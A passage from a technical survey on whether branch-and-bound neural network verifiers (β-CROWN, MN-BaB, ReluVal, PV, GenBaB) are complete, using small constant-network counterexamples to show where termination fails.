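Next it splits on y, fixing the signs for both ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). For y ≥ 0 the terms in y become y − y + 0 = 0, and the loss of 2/3 disappears. On the leaf x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, the expression reduces to m + x, which CROWN bounds below by m − 1. No ReLU is relaxed any more, so there are no slopes to optimise, and nothing is left to split. For 0 ≤ m < 2/3 the property holds, but this leaf and the other three, whose bounds are m − 1 or m − 2, stay undecided. Each leaf contains points with x = 0, so a check for empty leaves would discard none of them.

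Splitting on y first avoids this problem. In each half, there is no loss on y, the slope of 1/2 is still available for ReLU(x), and the bound is exactly m. A branching rule that computed the children's bounds before choosing would split on y here. But a verifier whose completeness depends on good branching choices does not meet the definition of completeness.

The algorithm that Xu and colleagues describe does more than their theorem requires. When it calls the LP solver, it checks whether the subproblem is empty and also computes a lower bound that includes the split constraints. On the leaf x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, that LP returns m, which decides the leaf. So the method can be complete even though the stated condition is too weak, provided that it calls the LP on every undecided leaf. The pseudocode calls the LP when the list of open subproblems reaches a threshold, which was 12,000 in the experiments.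 The example has only four leaves, so it would not reach that threshold. Completeness therefore depends on a further rule in the accompanying text, which is to use the LP when all unstable neurons have been split.

Xu and colleagues also try to eliminate more subproblems with each LP call. If the verifier uses the LP to prove a subproblem or show that it is empty, it then tries the LP on the parent. If that succeeds, it removes the parent's whole subtree.

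### A multiplier for each split

Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN method restores the missing constraints without an LP solver. It uses Lagrange multipliers to move these constraints into the function to be minimised.

For a split constraint z ≥ 0, choose any number β ≥ 0. Everywhere in the subproblem βz is at least 0, so f − βz is at most f. Hence

min of f over the subproblem ≥ min of (f − βz) over the subproblem ≥ min of (f − βz) over the box.

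The second step holds because the box contains the subproblem. For a constraint z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead of subtracting it. Each split has its own multiplier. The bound is valid for any non-negative multipliers, though a bad choice can make it loose.

On the leaf x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, the function m + x becomes m + (1 − β)x. Its minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 is

- m − (1 − β) for β ≤ 1, at x = −1;
- m − 2(β − 1) for β ≥ 1, at x = 2.

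With β = 0 this is CROWN's bound, m − 1. It rises to m at β = 1 and then falls. At β = 1 the minimised expression no longer depends on x, so it doesn't matter that the verifier minimises over too large a set. The table compares the two methods when the search splits on x first.

| Subproblem | CROWN's bound | Bound with the best β | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | m − 2/3 | m − 2/3 | m |
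| x ≥ 0 | m − 5/3 | m − 2/3 | m |
| x ≤ 0 | m − 8/3 | m − 2/3 | m |
| x ≥ 0, with y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0 | m − 1 | m | m |
| x ≤ 0, with y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0 | m − 2 | m | m |

In a deeper network, z is the output of earlier layers, so the multiplier enters during the backward pass. When the substitution reaches the inputs of a layer's ReLUs, the verifier subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron split to z ≥ 0 and adds β for each neuron split to z ≤ 0, then continues to the previous layer. This adds one term per layer, and for fixed multipliers the computation grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's.

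Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 properties of an image network with 3,756 ReLUs, using branching rules from the same family. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues averaged 2,455 branches and 106 seconds, while β-CROWN averaged 205 branches and 6 seconds. The two tools also tune the hidden neurons' intervals differently, so the multipliers may not account for all of the gain.

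### How a multiplier exposes an empty subproblem

Empty subproblems arise easily in this kind of search. Recomputing every neuron's interval after each split takes time, and Wang and colleagues updated only the interval of the neuron just split in their experiments. A ReLU may therefore still look unstable after earlier splits have determined its sign. If the verifier splits it, one half contains no inputs, or only boundary points.

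Suppose a network on [−1, 2] has the neurons ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x), and the search reaches the branch with x − 1 ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. No input satisfies both constraints. Suppose also that replacing the ReLUs by their linear pieces turns f into the constant −5 on this branch, a value that the real network never outputs. CROWN returns −5. With multipliers β₁ and β₂ the function becomes

−5 − β₁(x − 1) + β₂x.

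If both multipliers equal β, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −5 + β, which increases without limit as β grows. In linear programming, the original minimisation is called the primal problem and the maximisation over multipliers is called its dual. Here the dual is unbounded because the primal is infeasible. The verifier can discard the branch once β reaches 5, where the bound is 0.

Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints of a fully split subproblem contradict each other on the box. The multipliers must be larger when the constraints contradict each other by a smaller margin. With x ≥ 0.001 in place of x ≥ 1, the same calculation gives −5 + β/1000, so the multipliers must reach 5,000.

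In the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, two leaves are empty under strict inequalities, but each contains the single point x = 0 when the inequalities are ≤ and ≥. The best multipliers give a bound of 0 there, which is enough to prove the property without an LP solver.

### The completeness theorem

Wang and colleagues state that β-CROWN with activation splitting is sound and complete. It is sound because every choice of nonnegative multipliers β gives a valid lower bound. Completeness depends on the claim that the best multipliers give the exact minimum on a fully split subproblem.

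At a leaf, the propagated function is linear in x, and its coefficients depend linearly on the vector of multipliers. Write it as (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c, where the vectors a and q, the matrix P and the number c come from the network's weights and biases and the chosen signs. If the box has centre x₀ and extends by ε in each direction, its minimum over the box is

g(β) = (a + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c,

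where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first and third terms are linear in β, and the second is minus a norm of a linear expression, so g is concave. It can have no local maximum that is lower than the global one. In a partly split subproblem the verifier also tunes slopes and hidden intervals, and the joint problem is usually not concave. At a leaf no ReLU is relaxed, so neither slopes nor hidden intervals affect the bound.

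The argument also uses linear-programming duality. Every g(β) is at most the minimum of the leaf's LP. If the leaf contains an input, the largest g(β) equals this minimum by strong duality. If it contains none, g is unbounded above. Maximising g would therefore give the same result as the exact LP, and the finite-tree proof would still hold.

The theorem also covers the two-input example, which the feasibility check did not. But its proof relies on gradient ascent converging to the best β, and convergence does not guarantee reaching the maximum in finitely many steps. The consequences depend on the sign of the leaf's minimum.

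If the minimum is positive, approximate multipliers are enough to prove the leaf. In the example, the leaf's bound is non-negative for every β from 1 − m to 1 + m/2. With m = 0.1, that range is 0.9 to 1.05, and a convergent method reaches it in finitely many steps.

If m = 0, the range shrinks to the single value β = 1. An iterative method may keep approaching this value without reaching it, and so always return a bound slightly below 0. An exact method can finish, because on a box g has finitely many linear pieces and maximising it is again a linear program. For one multiplier, it would be enough to search the points where the pieces meet.

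When a property is violated, the dual method can find the correct minimum without finding an input that attains it. Let m = −0.1, so that f* = −0.1 and only inputs with |x| < 0.1 are counterexamples. The bound on the leaf converges to −0.1, but the verifier still needs an input with f < 0. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the input that minimises the propagated linear function. That input is x = −1 for β < 1, where f = 0.9, and x = 2 for β > 1, where f = 1.9. At β = 1 every x is a minimiser, so the choice is arbitrary. An exact LP returns x = 0 along with the value, and an ordinary gradient attack on the network would probably find a counterexample here too.

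### Twenty gradient steps

In practice, verifiers stop the optimisation well before convergence. Xu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later one. Wang and colleagues took 20 steps using the gradient method Adam. When the gradient keeps its direction, Adam's steps are about as long as a preset learning rate. The learning rate for the multipliers started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% per step.

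With those settings, β starts at 0 on the example leaf. The gradient is positive and constant, so the 20 steps raise β to about 0.83. The bound is then about m − 0.17, so a leaf with m = 0.1 remains undecided, although β-CROWN could prove it in principle. More steps on the same schedule would help here, but not always. The steps shrink so fast that even infinitely many add up to only about 2.5, and the empty branch above needs multipliers of 5. A verifier that passes multipliers from parent to child starts closer to the right values and may need fewer steps.

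Wang and colleagues acknowledge that insufficient convergence can leave an empty subproblem undetected, and that this weakens the bound without making it wrong. For completeness, they propose a line search at fully split leaves, which chooses each step length anew instead of following a schedule. This would remove the limit of 2.5, but the case of zero margin would still require an exact maximum. Their pseudocode has no separate step for such leaves. They add that in most real cases the verifier finishes or times out before it has split every unstable ReLU, which explains why the gap has little effect on benchmark results. The gap matters more for small networks, where a search can reach fully split leaves.

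An implementation that still has a negative bound at a fully split subproblem has to continue the optimisation, pass the subproblem to an exact solver, or answer "unknown". If it answers "unknown", it isn't complete, even if the theorem holds for ideal multipliers.

### Constraints on several neurons and smaller boxes

Later methods are mostly designed to make such leaves rarer. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) adds linear constraints that involve several neurons of a layer at once. These constraints capture relations between neurons that the triangle relaxation misses because it treats each ReLU separately.

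In the two-input example, write a for the relaxed value of ReLU(y) and b for that of ReLU(−y). The real network always satisfies a − b = y, but the two triangles allow a − b to exceed y, and this causes the whole loss of 2/3. Add the constraint a − b − y ≤ 0 with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. The terms in y become

y − a + b + γ(a − b − y) = (1 − γ)(y − a + b),

which vanish at γ = 1. With slope 1/2 for ReLU(x), the bound is m before any split, and the verifier never reaches the troublesome leaves.

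Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, tunes the γ multipliers by gradient ascent together with the slopes and the β multipliers. Any non-negative values are again valid. The same mechanism works for any linear constraint on the neurons, including cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed points violate. They report that MN-BaB certified up to 28% more than earlier tools on difficult networks.

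To show completeness, they refer to the result of Wang and colleagues, which the extra constraints don't strengthen. At a fully split leaf the LP is already exact, so a real run of the network attains its minimum, and an inequality that every real run satisfies cannot raise that minimum. Deciding the leaf still requires the right β, which gradient ascent may not reach.

Computing such constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small set of neurons, chosen with the heuristics that normally select the next split. In the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49% more robustness queries on networks for handwritten digits and cut the running time by 17%. They prove that the resulting neuron bounds are sound and no looser than those from single-neuron relaxations,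 but this does not establish that a search using the bounds will terminate.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) addresses the cause of CROWN's failure more directly. It uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input region that are irrelevant to a subproblem or already verified, and to tighten the intervals of hidden neurons. The computation runs on a GPU without an external solver and is part of α,β-CROWN. In the two-input example, the constraint x ≥ 0 would shrink the range of x from [−1, 2] to [0, 2], and CROWN would then return m on the leaf x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 without any multiplier. On the empty branch, applying x ≥ 1 and then x ≤ 0 to [−1, 2] gives an empty interval.

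These cases are easy because each constraint involves a single input. If the example uses |x − y| instead of |x|, the split constraint becomes x − y ≥ 0. The points of [−1, 2]² that satisfy it form a triangle that touches all four sides of the square, so the smallest box around them is the square itself. On that leaf the function is m + x − y. Minimising it over the box gives m − 3, while β = 1 gives m. Shrinking the box can save many splits, but a complete verifier still has to enforce the split constraints exactly at the leaves where shrinking is not enough.

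## Input bisection: convergence without guaranteed termination

With input bisection, every subproblem is a box, and CROWN minimises over exactly that box. No split constraints are lost, so the failure described in the last section cannot occur. But a verifier can keep halving boxes forever, so the finite-tree argument no longer applies, because it relies on activation splitting running out of ReLUs after at most N splits on a path. The global lower bound still converges to f*, but whether this determines the sign of f* depends on the margin.

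### The convergence theorem

The theory comes from global optimisation, which looks for the lowest point of functions that may have many local minima. *Convergence and restart in branch-and-bound algorithms for global optimization* (Tuy and Horst, 1988) studies when branch-and-bound searches converge, and *Branch and Bound* (Horst and Tuy, 1990) is a textbook treatment of the method.

For a box B, let w(B) be the length of its longest edge and L(B) the verifier's lower bound on f there. The bounding error is the true minimum of f over B minus L(B). Suppose that f is continuous and that

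- every infinite sequence of boxes, each contained in the one before, shrinks to a single point;
- the bounding error tends to 0 as w(B) tends to 0;
- the verifier always splits the open box with the lowest bound.

Then either the search stops or the global lower bound tends to f*.

To prove convergence, suppose the search never stops. Its tree is then infinite, and since each split produces only two boxes, the tree contains an infinite path of nested boxes B₁, B₂, and so on. When the verifier split B_k, that box had the lowest bound, so L(B_k) was the global lower bound and could not exceed f*. The minimum of f over B_k is at least f*, so L(B_k) lies below f* by no more than the bounding error, which tends to 0 as k grows. If children keep their parent's bound whenever it is higher, the global lower bound never falls, so it converges to f* over the whole run.

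The same boxes shrink to a point, and because f is continuous, its values in the boxes approach its value at that point. The bounds L(B_k) approach both this value and f*, so the two are equal and the point is a minimiser. The values of f at the inputs the verifier tests in these boxes therefore tend to f*. Wechsung and Barton (2014), in *Global optimization of bounded factorable functions with discontinuities*, point out that the standard theory assumes continuity throughout, and they extend it to functions with jumps. ReLU networks don't need the extension because they are continuous.

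The condition on shrinking boxes rules out some ways of choosing which input to halve. Take two inputs x and y in [−1, 2], and let f be the constant network from the earlier sections, applied to y alone. A rule that always halves x leaves the bound at m − 2/3, even if m = 0.1 and the property holds. Always halving the longest edge avoids this. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, characterised the rules that allow convergence. All four rules they studied do, but their computing times differ substantially.

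### Positive, negative and zero worst-case values

If f* > 0, the search ends with "verified". A global lower bound that tends to a positive number becomes positive after finitely many steps, and by then every box has a non-negative bound. The order in which the verifier processes the boxes does not matter if the bounding error shrinks uniformly, because the verifier can then prove every box below a certain width.

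If f* < 0, the search eventually tests an input with a negative value and ends with "violated". It needs these tests because a verifier that computed only lower bounds would keep splitting the box containing the minimiser, whose bound is always negative.

The order does matter for violated properties. Consider

f(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1.9)

on [−1, 2], which is 0 up to x = 1.9 and falls to −0.1 at x = 2. Suppose that a verifier tests only midpoints and searches depth-first, finishing the left half of each box before it looks at the right half. It cuts at 0.5 and then never leaves [−1, 0.5], because the box around 0 always keeps a slightly negative bound. The violation lies in the other half, which the verifier never examines. If it took boxes in the order of their creation, it would reach the midpoint 1.90625 after four cuts on that side and find f = −0.00625 there.

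If f* = 0, the bound approaches 0 from below and may never reach it. Testing cannot help because there is no violation to find. At any moment the verifier has a slightly negative bound and no counterexample, which is consistent with a worst-case value of 0, 10⁻⁹ or −10⁻⁹. Ordinary optimisation avoids this difficulty by stopping once the gap is within a chosen tolerance, which takes finitely many steps. Deciding the sign of f* allows no such tolerance unless the verifier offers a weaker guarantee, such as δ-completeness.

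### The constant network under bisection

The network f(x) = m + x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2] has f* = m, and its triangle bound is loose only on boxes with 0 in their interior. After n rounds of bisection, every cut lies at a point −1 + 3k/2ⁿ for some whole number k. This equals 0 only if 3k = 2ⁿ, but no power of 2 is divisible by 3. So no cut lands on 0, and after every round exactly one box has 0 in its interior.

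The position of 0 in that box follows a simple pattern. At first it lies one third of the way along [−1, 2]. In the half [−1, 0.5] it lies two thirds of the way along, in [−0.25, 0.5] one third again, and so on. The box has width 3/2ⁿ, so the formula u|l|/(u − l) gives a loss of

(1/3) · (2/3) · 3/2ⁿ = (2/3)/2ⁿ.

The one open box therefore has the bound m − (2/3)/2ⁿ. All other boxes have the exact bound m, and the verifier discards them if m ≥ 0.

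For m = 0.01 the proof takes 7 bisections, and for m = 0.000001 it takes 20. Each bisection requires two bound computations in addition to the initial one, for totals of 15 and 41. With a single input, even a tiny margin therefore needs little computation. But for m = 0 the search never finishes, although one activation split is enough to decide the property.

This failure depends on where the cuts fall. If the starting box is [−1, 1], the first cut is at 0, both neurons become stable in each half, and bisection also proves the property for m = 0.

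Looser bounds make the search harder. Interval arithmetic gives the bound m − w on every box of width w, whether or not the box contains 0. For m = 0.01 the verifier must cut the whole interval into 512 boxes, and for m = 0 it can never discard a box. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives bisection with interval arithmetic, processing boxes in the order they were created, as an example of a complete verifier. The paper requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, but this verifier never finishes on the constant network with m = 0.

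### More inputs

Now suppose the network has five inputs, each in [−1, 2], and f remains the same function of x₁ alone. The ReLUs switch between active and inactive at the surface x₁ = 0, which spans the input box in the other four dimensions. Every small box that this surface crosses has a loose bound.

Longest-edge bisection cuts all five coordinates in turn. For m = 0.01 it must cut x₁ seven times, and by then it has cut each of the other four coordinates six or seven times, depending on how it breaks ties. The surface then crosses between 2^(4·6) = 2²⁴ and 2^(4·7) = 2²⁸ boxes, or about 17 million to 268 million. In general, if there are d inputs and x₁ needs n cuts, the number of boxes crossed is between 2^((d−1)(n−1)) and 2^((d−1)n), so it grows roughly as (1/m)^(d−1).

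| Margin m | Cuts of x₁ | Boxes crossed by the surface, d = 1 | Boxes crossed by the surface, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2⁸ to 2¹² |
| 0.01 | 7 | 1 | 2²⁴ to 2²⁸ |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 2³⁶ to 2⁴⁰ |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 1 | 2⁷⁶ to 2⁸⁰ |
| 0 | no number suffices | 1 | grows without limit |

A rule that cut only x₁ would need seven cuts for m = 0.01. But cutting only x₁ is not enough if the surface is tilted by replacing x₁ in the formula with the sum z = x₁ + … + x₅. The verifier's bound on a box centred on the surface z = 0 is then loose by a quarter of the sum of the box's edge lengths, so the box must be narrow in every direction before the verifier can discard it. The number of boxes again grows roughly as (1/m)⁴, whereas activation splitting still needs one split.

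Cutting every coordinate of a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. In their experiments, Ugare and colleagues split inputs for the five-input aircraft networks and ReLUs for the image classifiers.

### First-order error and the cluster problem

The amount of computation also depends on how quickly the bounding error falls as boxes shrink. A bounding method has convergence order β if its error on a box of width w is at most τw^β for some constant τ (Kannan and Barton, 2017, *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*). Halving the width halves this limit for a first-order method and quarters it for a second-order method.

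In the worst case, the verifier can discard a box containing the minimiser only when

w ≤ (ε/τ)^(1/β),

where ε is the tolerance. In verification the margin takes the place of ε, because that box closes when the error is no larger than f*. With τ = 1 and a margin of 0.0001, a first-order method needs a box of width 0.0001, but a second-order method needs only 0.01.

Neighbouring boxes cause trouble too, since f is nearly as low there as at the minimum. Du and Kearfott observed in 1994 that searches can visit huge numbers of small boxes near a global minimiser, and they called this the cluster problem. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, estimated the number of boxes for a smooth function with a single minimiser. Near such a minimum f rises quadratically, so the points where it is within ε of the minimum fill a region whose radius is proportional to √ε.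 A first-order method has to cover this region with boxes of width proportional to ε. In n dimensions that takes a number of boxes proportional to

(√ε/ε)ⁿ = (1/ε)^(n/2).

With five inputs, making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by 100,000. With a second-order method, the region and the boxes shrink at the same rate, so the number of boxes does not depend on ε.

Wechsung and colleagues found that the constant τ still matters. Let λ be the smallest curvature of f at the minimum, and suppose the minimiser lies at the centre of its box. If τ is at most λ/8, a second-order method needs only one box to cover the region. If τ is at most λ/4, then 1 + 2n boxes are enough. Above 9λ/4, their estimate of the number of boxes grows exponentially with n.

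ReLU networks have no curvature, so these counts don't carry over directly. The triangle relaxation's error is at most a quarter of the width of a neuron's interval, which makes it first-order. It stays first-order at a kink however small the box is, because a piecewise linear function looks the same near a kink at every magnification. Halving the box therefore halves the error, as on the constant network, where it fell from 2/3 to 1/3 to 1/6.

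A sharp minimum offsets this disadvantage. If f rises linearly in every direction from the minimiser, the points within ε of the minimum fill a region whose radius is proportional to ε rather than √ε. First-order boxes then shrink at the same rate as the region, so their number stays bounded. Kannan and Barton prove this for constrained problems in which f rises linearly in every permitted direction, and cite an earlier analysis with a similar conclusion for a minimiser at a kink.

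Their count assumes finitely many global minimisers, which excludes the five-input constant network, where every point is a minimiser and the verifier has to resolve the whole surface x₁ = 0. Trained networks probably fall between these extremes. The number of boxes depends on how much of the kink surfaces lies where f is so close to 0 that the bounding error leaves its sign undetermined.

### What ReluVal proves about refinement

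ReluVal is an early verifier built on bisection. Its paper, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), gives an explicit convergence argument for neural networks. The paper's motivating example is a small network that computes a steering angle (2x + 3y) − (x + y) from a distance x in [4, 6] and an approach angle y in [1, 5]. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

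Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first bracket and [5, 11] for the second, so the output range is [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. Splitting the range of y at 3 gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20] for the two halves, which are narrow enough to prove it. ReluVal also keeps formulas instead of numbers where it can. Here it simplifies the output to x + 2y and gets the exact range [6, 16] without splitting.

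The general argument uses a Lipschitz condition on interval arithmetic itself: for some constant L, an input box of width w always leads to an output interval of width at most Lw. Applying a ReLU never widens an interval, and a linear layer multiplies the width by at most a fixed factor, so every ReLU network with finitely many layers satisfies the condition. Now cut each coordinate of the input box X into N equal pieces. On each small box the computed output interval has width at most L·w(X)/N and contains a real output. The combined range can therefore extend beyond the true range by at most that much at either end, and the total error is at most

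2L·w(X)/N.

On the constant network, interval arithmetic returns [m − w, m + w] for a box of width w, so L = 2. The theorem bounds the total error by 12/N, and the actual error is 6/N.

Splitting each of the d coordinates into N pieces makes N^d boxes. The error bound requires all of them, but the formula in the paper takes the union over only the N boxes along the diagonal of the grid, which don't cover X when d > 1.

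Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that refinement "always converges in finite steps". Their proof shows that splitting the input into finitely many pieces can bring the error in the bound below any chosen positive value. If f* is positive, an error smaller than f* is enough to prove the property, but if f* = 0, it is possible that no finite number of pieces is enough.

Even with a positive margin, the theorem can require an impractically large number of pieces. L can be as large as the product of the layers' factors, where the factor for a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights going into one neuron. With seven layers and a factor of 10 each, L could reach 10⁷. For a box of width 1 and a margin of 0.01, the theorem would then require a billion pieces per coordinate.

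In practice, ReluVal needs far fewer cuts because it cuts only where the bounds are inconclusive, and its formulas give much tighter bounds. It cuts the coordinate with the largest estimated influence on the output, computed as the coordinate's width times a bound on the gradient. On the five-input constant network, this rule cuts only x₁, and with ReluVal's bounds, nine cuts prove the property for m = 0.01. If the output can only rise or only fall along a coordinate, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that coordinate's interval.

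By default, ReluVal tests the midpoint of each box for violations, and it returns "timeout" after a preset number of iterations. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex on the aircraft networks. ReluVal also took less than 4 hours to prove a property that Reluplex had failed to decide in 5 days.

### Exact solves on small boxes

For ReLU networks, a verifier can guarantee termination by combining input bisection with activation splitting. It bisects until a box is narrower than a chosen width, then passes the box to activation splitting with exact linear programs. Bisection produces only finitely many boxes before this point, provided that the cutting rule makes every box shrink. Each exact search is also finite, so the combined search always ends with the correct answer. On the constant network with m = 0, three bisections leave the box [−0.25, 0.125] open,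 and one activation split then proves the property on that box.

Any positive width preserves completeness, so the choice affects only speed. Small boxes help because few ReLUs are unstable in them. If the computed intervals are accurate, a ReLU remains unstable in a tiny box only when the surface where it switches passes through the box or very close to it. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer, these surfaces are hyperplanes, and at most d of them meet at any point unless they are specially aligned. Each exact search in a small enough box then has at most 2^d leaves, or 32 for five inputs, however many neurons the layer contains.

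Bisection could even finish without an exact solver if there were a known limit on how close to 0 a negative f* can be. Suppose m in the constant network is known to be a multiple of 0.001. With m = 0, ten bisections raise the bound to about −0.00065. No negative multiple of 0.001 is that close to 0, so m must be at least 0 and the property holds.

The same reasoning works in theory for every ReLU network with rational weights and a rational input box. The worst-case value f* is the optimum of one of finitely many rational linear programs, so it is a fraction whose denominator is at most some computable number D. A negative f* is then at most −1/D, so a global lower bound above −1/D proves the property. But for networks of practical size, D is extremely large, and so is the number of boxes needed to reach such a bound.

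### Probabilities that converge

Bisection has a completeness theorem for probabilistic verification, which determines whether the probability that a random input satisfies a condition is high enough, for example whether at least 99% of the inputs from a given distribution satisfy f ≥ 0. Probabilistic verification also covers comparisons between probabilities, such as whether a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others.

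PV, the verifier of Boetius and colleagues, bisects the input space and computes lower and upper bounds on f for each box. If the lower bound is at least 0, the whole box satisfies f ≥ 0, and if the upper bound is negative, the whole box violates it. The total probability of the satisfying boxes is a lower bound ℓ on p, the probability that f ≥ 0, and 1 minus the total probability of the violating boxes is an upper bound u. PV refines ℓ and u until they prove or disprove the statement being verified.

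The convergence result says that ℓ and u both tend to p under four conditions:

- The bounds on f close in on its true value as a box shrinks to a point. Boetius and colleagues prove this for interval arithmetic and for CROWN.
- The splitting rule keeps returning to every coordinate.
- The verifier eventually selects every open box that has positive probability.
- The probability that f is exactly 0 is zero.

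The formal version of the splitting condition requires only that each box have some descendant that is narrower in each coordinate. The proof relies on the stronger condition that all remaining boxes shrink to points. Longest-edge bisection satisfies this stronger condition on bounded boxes.

The statement can be written as F ≥ 0, where F is computed from the probabilities. For the 99% question, F = p − 0.99. The completeness theorem adds the assumption that F is not exactly 0. PV is then complete for every problem in which each condition on the network has probability zero of being met with exact equality. If F is positive, converging bounds eventually prove the statement, and if F is negative, they eventually disprove it. F = 0 is the same borderline case as f* = 0.

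The theorem's assumption about exact equality excludes the constant network with m = 0, for which f is 0 everywhere and p = 1. Interval arithmetic never decides any box for this network, so ℓ stays at 0 and u at 1. With the triangle relaxation, only the box around 0 remains undecided. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, this box has probability 1/2ⁿ after n bisections, so seven bisections give ℓ = 1 − 1/128, which is enough to prove p ≥ 0.99.

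Unlike verification of a probabilistic statement, ordinary verification thus can't tolerate a small undecided region. If every part of the input box has positive probability, the ordinary property holds exactly when p = 1. It can be written as the probabilistic statement p − 1 ≥ 0, so F = p − 1 is 0 whenever the property holds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any ordinary property that holds, so it doesn't support the claim that plain bisection is complete.

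Boetius and colleagues call their assumption only mildly restrictive, because a user can replace F ≥ 0 by F ≥ ε, and f ≥ 0 by f ≥ ε, for an arbitrarily small ε > 0. A network has only finitely many flat regions, so for almost every ε, the set where f = ε has probability zero. But if F lies between 0 and ε, the original statement is true and the new one is false. The new statement also has its own borderline at F = ε, and the search may still be very long when F is close to ε.

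Their experiments use a splitting rule that the theorem doesn't cover. The rule uses interval arithmetic to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bounds, and it performed best. A variant that cuts the longest edge at every k-th level satisfies the theorem's condition and performed comparably. The benchmarks have one to eight inputs.

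## Smooth activation functions and answers up to a tolerance

Activation splitting ends because each ReLU has two linear pieces, and one split separates them. Many networks use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 has the same shape between −1 and 1. Neither function is linear on any interval. A verifier can split a neuron's interval [l, u] at a point p and treat [l, p] and [p, u] separately, but the function is still curved on both parts. The neuron therefore needs a relaxation after every split, so a path in the search tree can split the same neuron any number of times, and the bound of N splits per path no longer holds. The β-CROWN theorem of Wang and colleagues covers only ReLU networks. They acknowledge as a limitation that branch and bound remains possible for other activations, but completeness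 is "difficult to guarantee".

### A constant network made of sigmoids

The identity σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 gives a smooth counterpart to the constant ReLU network. On [−1, 2], let

f(x) = m + σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1.

Again f(x) = m everywhere, so f* = m. The sigmoid is concave on [1, 2], so the best straight line below σ(x) is the chord between its endpoints. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the best line below σ(−x) comes from a tangent above σ(x). Adding the two lines gives a lower bound that falls short of m by the largest vertical gap between the curve and the chord, about 0.0116. Splitting the piece at 1.5 reduces this gap to about 0.0030 on the left half and 0.0028 on the right.

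Each halving divides the loss by roughly four, whereas the triangle relaxation's loss at a kink only halves. For m = 0.01, two rounds of bisection over the whole interval prove the property, while the ReLU network needs seven. But the sigmoid is curved almost everywhere, whereas a ReLU's error is confined to its kink, so for m = 0.000001 the verifier has to cut [−1, 2] into about 400 pieces, compared with 21 for the ReLU network.

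For m = 0, the search never ends, wherever the cuts are made. Any finite tree has a leaf that covers an interval of positive length, where the curve and its chord differ, so the bound there is below 0. By contrast, the ReLU network with m = 0 needed a single activation split. Adding the identity σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 as a constraint would let the verifier finish at once, but no one knows a general method for finding every identity a proof might need.

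### How GenBaB splits a curved function

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach of β-CROWN to sigmoids, tanh, sine, multiplication, division and other functions. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB branches on a value z that feeds into a nonlinear function, cutting the interval of z at a point p. One cut can tighten the relaxations of several functions. In an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, the same value can enter both a tanh and a multiplication. As in β-CROWN, the bound computation uses multipliers to include the constraints z ≤ p and z ≥ p.

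With a ReLU, 0 is the only sensible place to cut. For a curved function, the midpoint is often a poor choice. GenBaB looks for the cut point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut. It computes these points in advance for a grid of intervals and stores them in a table. During the search it looks up the closest interval, and if the table has no valid point, it cuts at the midpoint. The table is built once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 761 seconds for an LSTM.

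GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the bound that each candidate would produce. For these estimates, it reuses linear bounds stored during the first verification attempt, which bound each neuron directly in terms of the input. This avoids propagating bounds back through all earlier layers for every candidate, as an exact calculation would.

The evidence for the method is experimental. Shi and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with a limit of 300 seconds per instance, after removing instances that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could disprove. On a small network with sine activations, α,β-CROWN without branching verified 4 of 100 instances. Cutting at midpoints, with BaBSR adapted to choose the neuron, raised this to 9, and the full GenBaB method raised it to 60. On a larger sigmoid network, the count rose only from 16 to 24. In a benchmark from electric power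 planning, which combines a network with sines, products and squares, an attack disproved one of the 23 instances and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without branching.

Shi and colleagues also used attacks to check the number of images reported as verified. On one sigmoid network, attacks showed that at most 92 of 100 images could be robust. An earlier publication had reported 96 as verified with the tool Marabou, so at least four of those proofs must have been wrong.

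GenBaB's bounds are all valid in exact arithmetic, so its proofs are sound. Shi and colleagues claim tighter bounds and more verified instances. Their loop ends when no subproblem is left or when time runs out, and they do not claim that it would always end without the time limit.

The convergence argument for input bisection applies to GenBaB only under stronger assumptions. If the search split every relevant interval ever more finely and found the best multipliers, the lower bound would tend to f*, and the search would prove any property with a positive margin. But GenBaB picks the neuron with the best estimated improvement, which does not guarantee that it will return to all the others. Even with a rule that guaranteed this, the search would not prove a property with f* = 0, as the sigmoid network shows.

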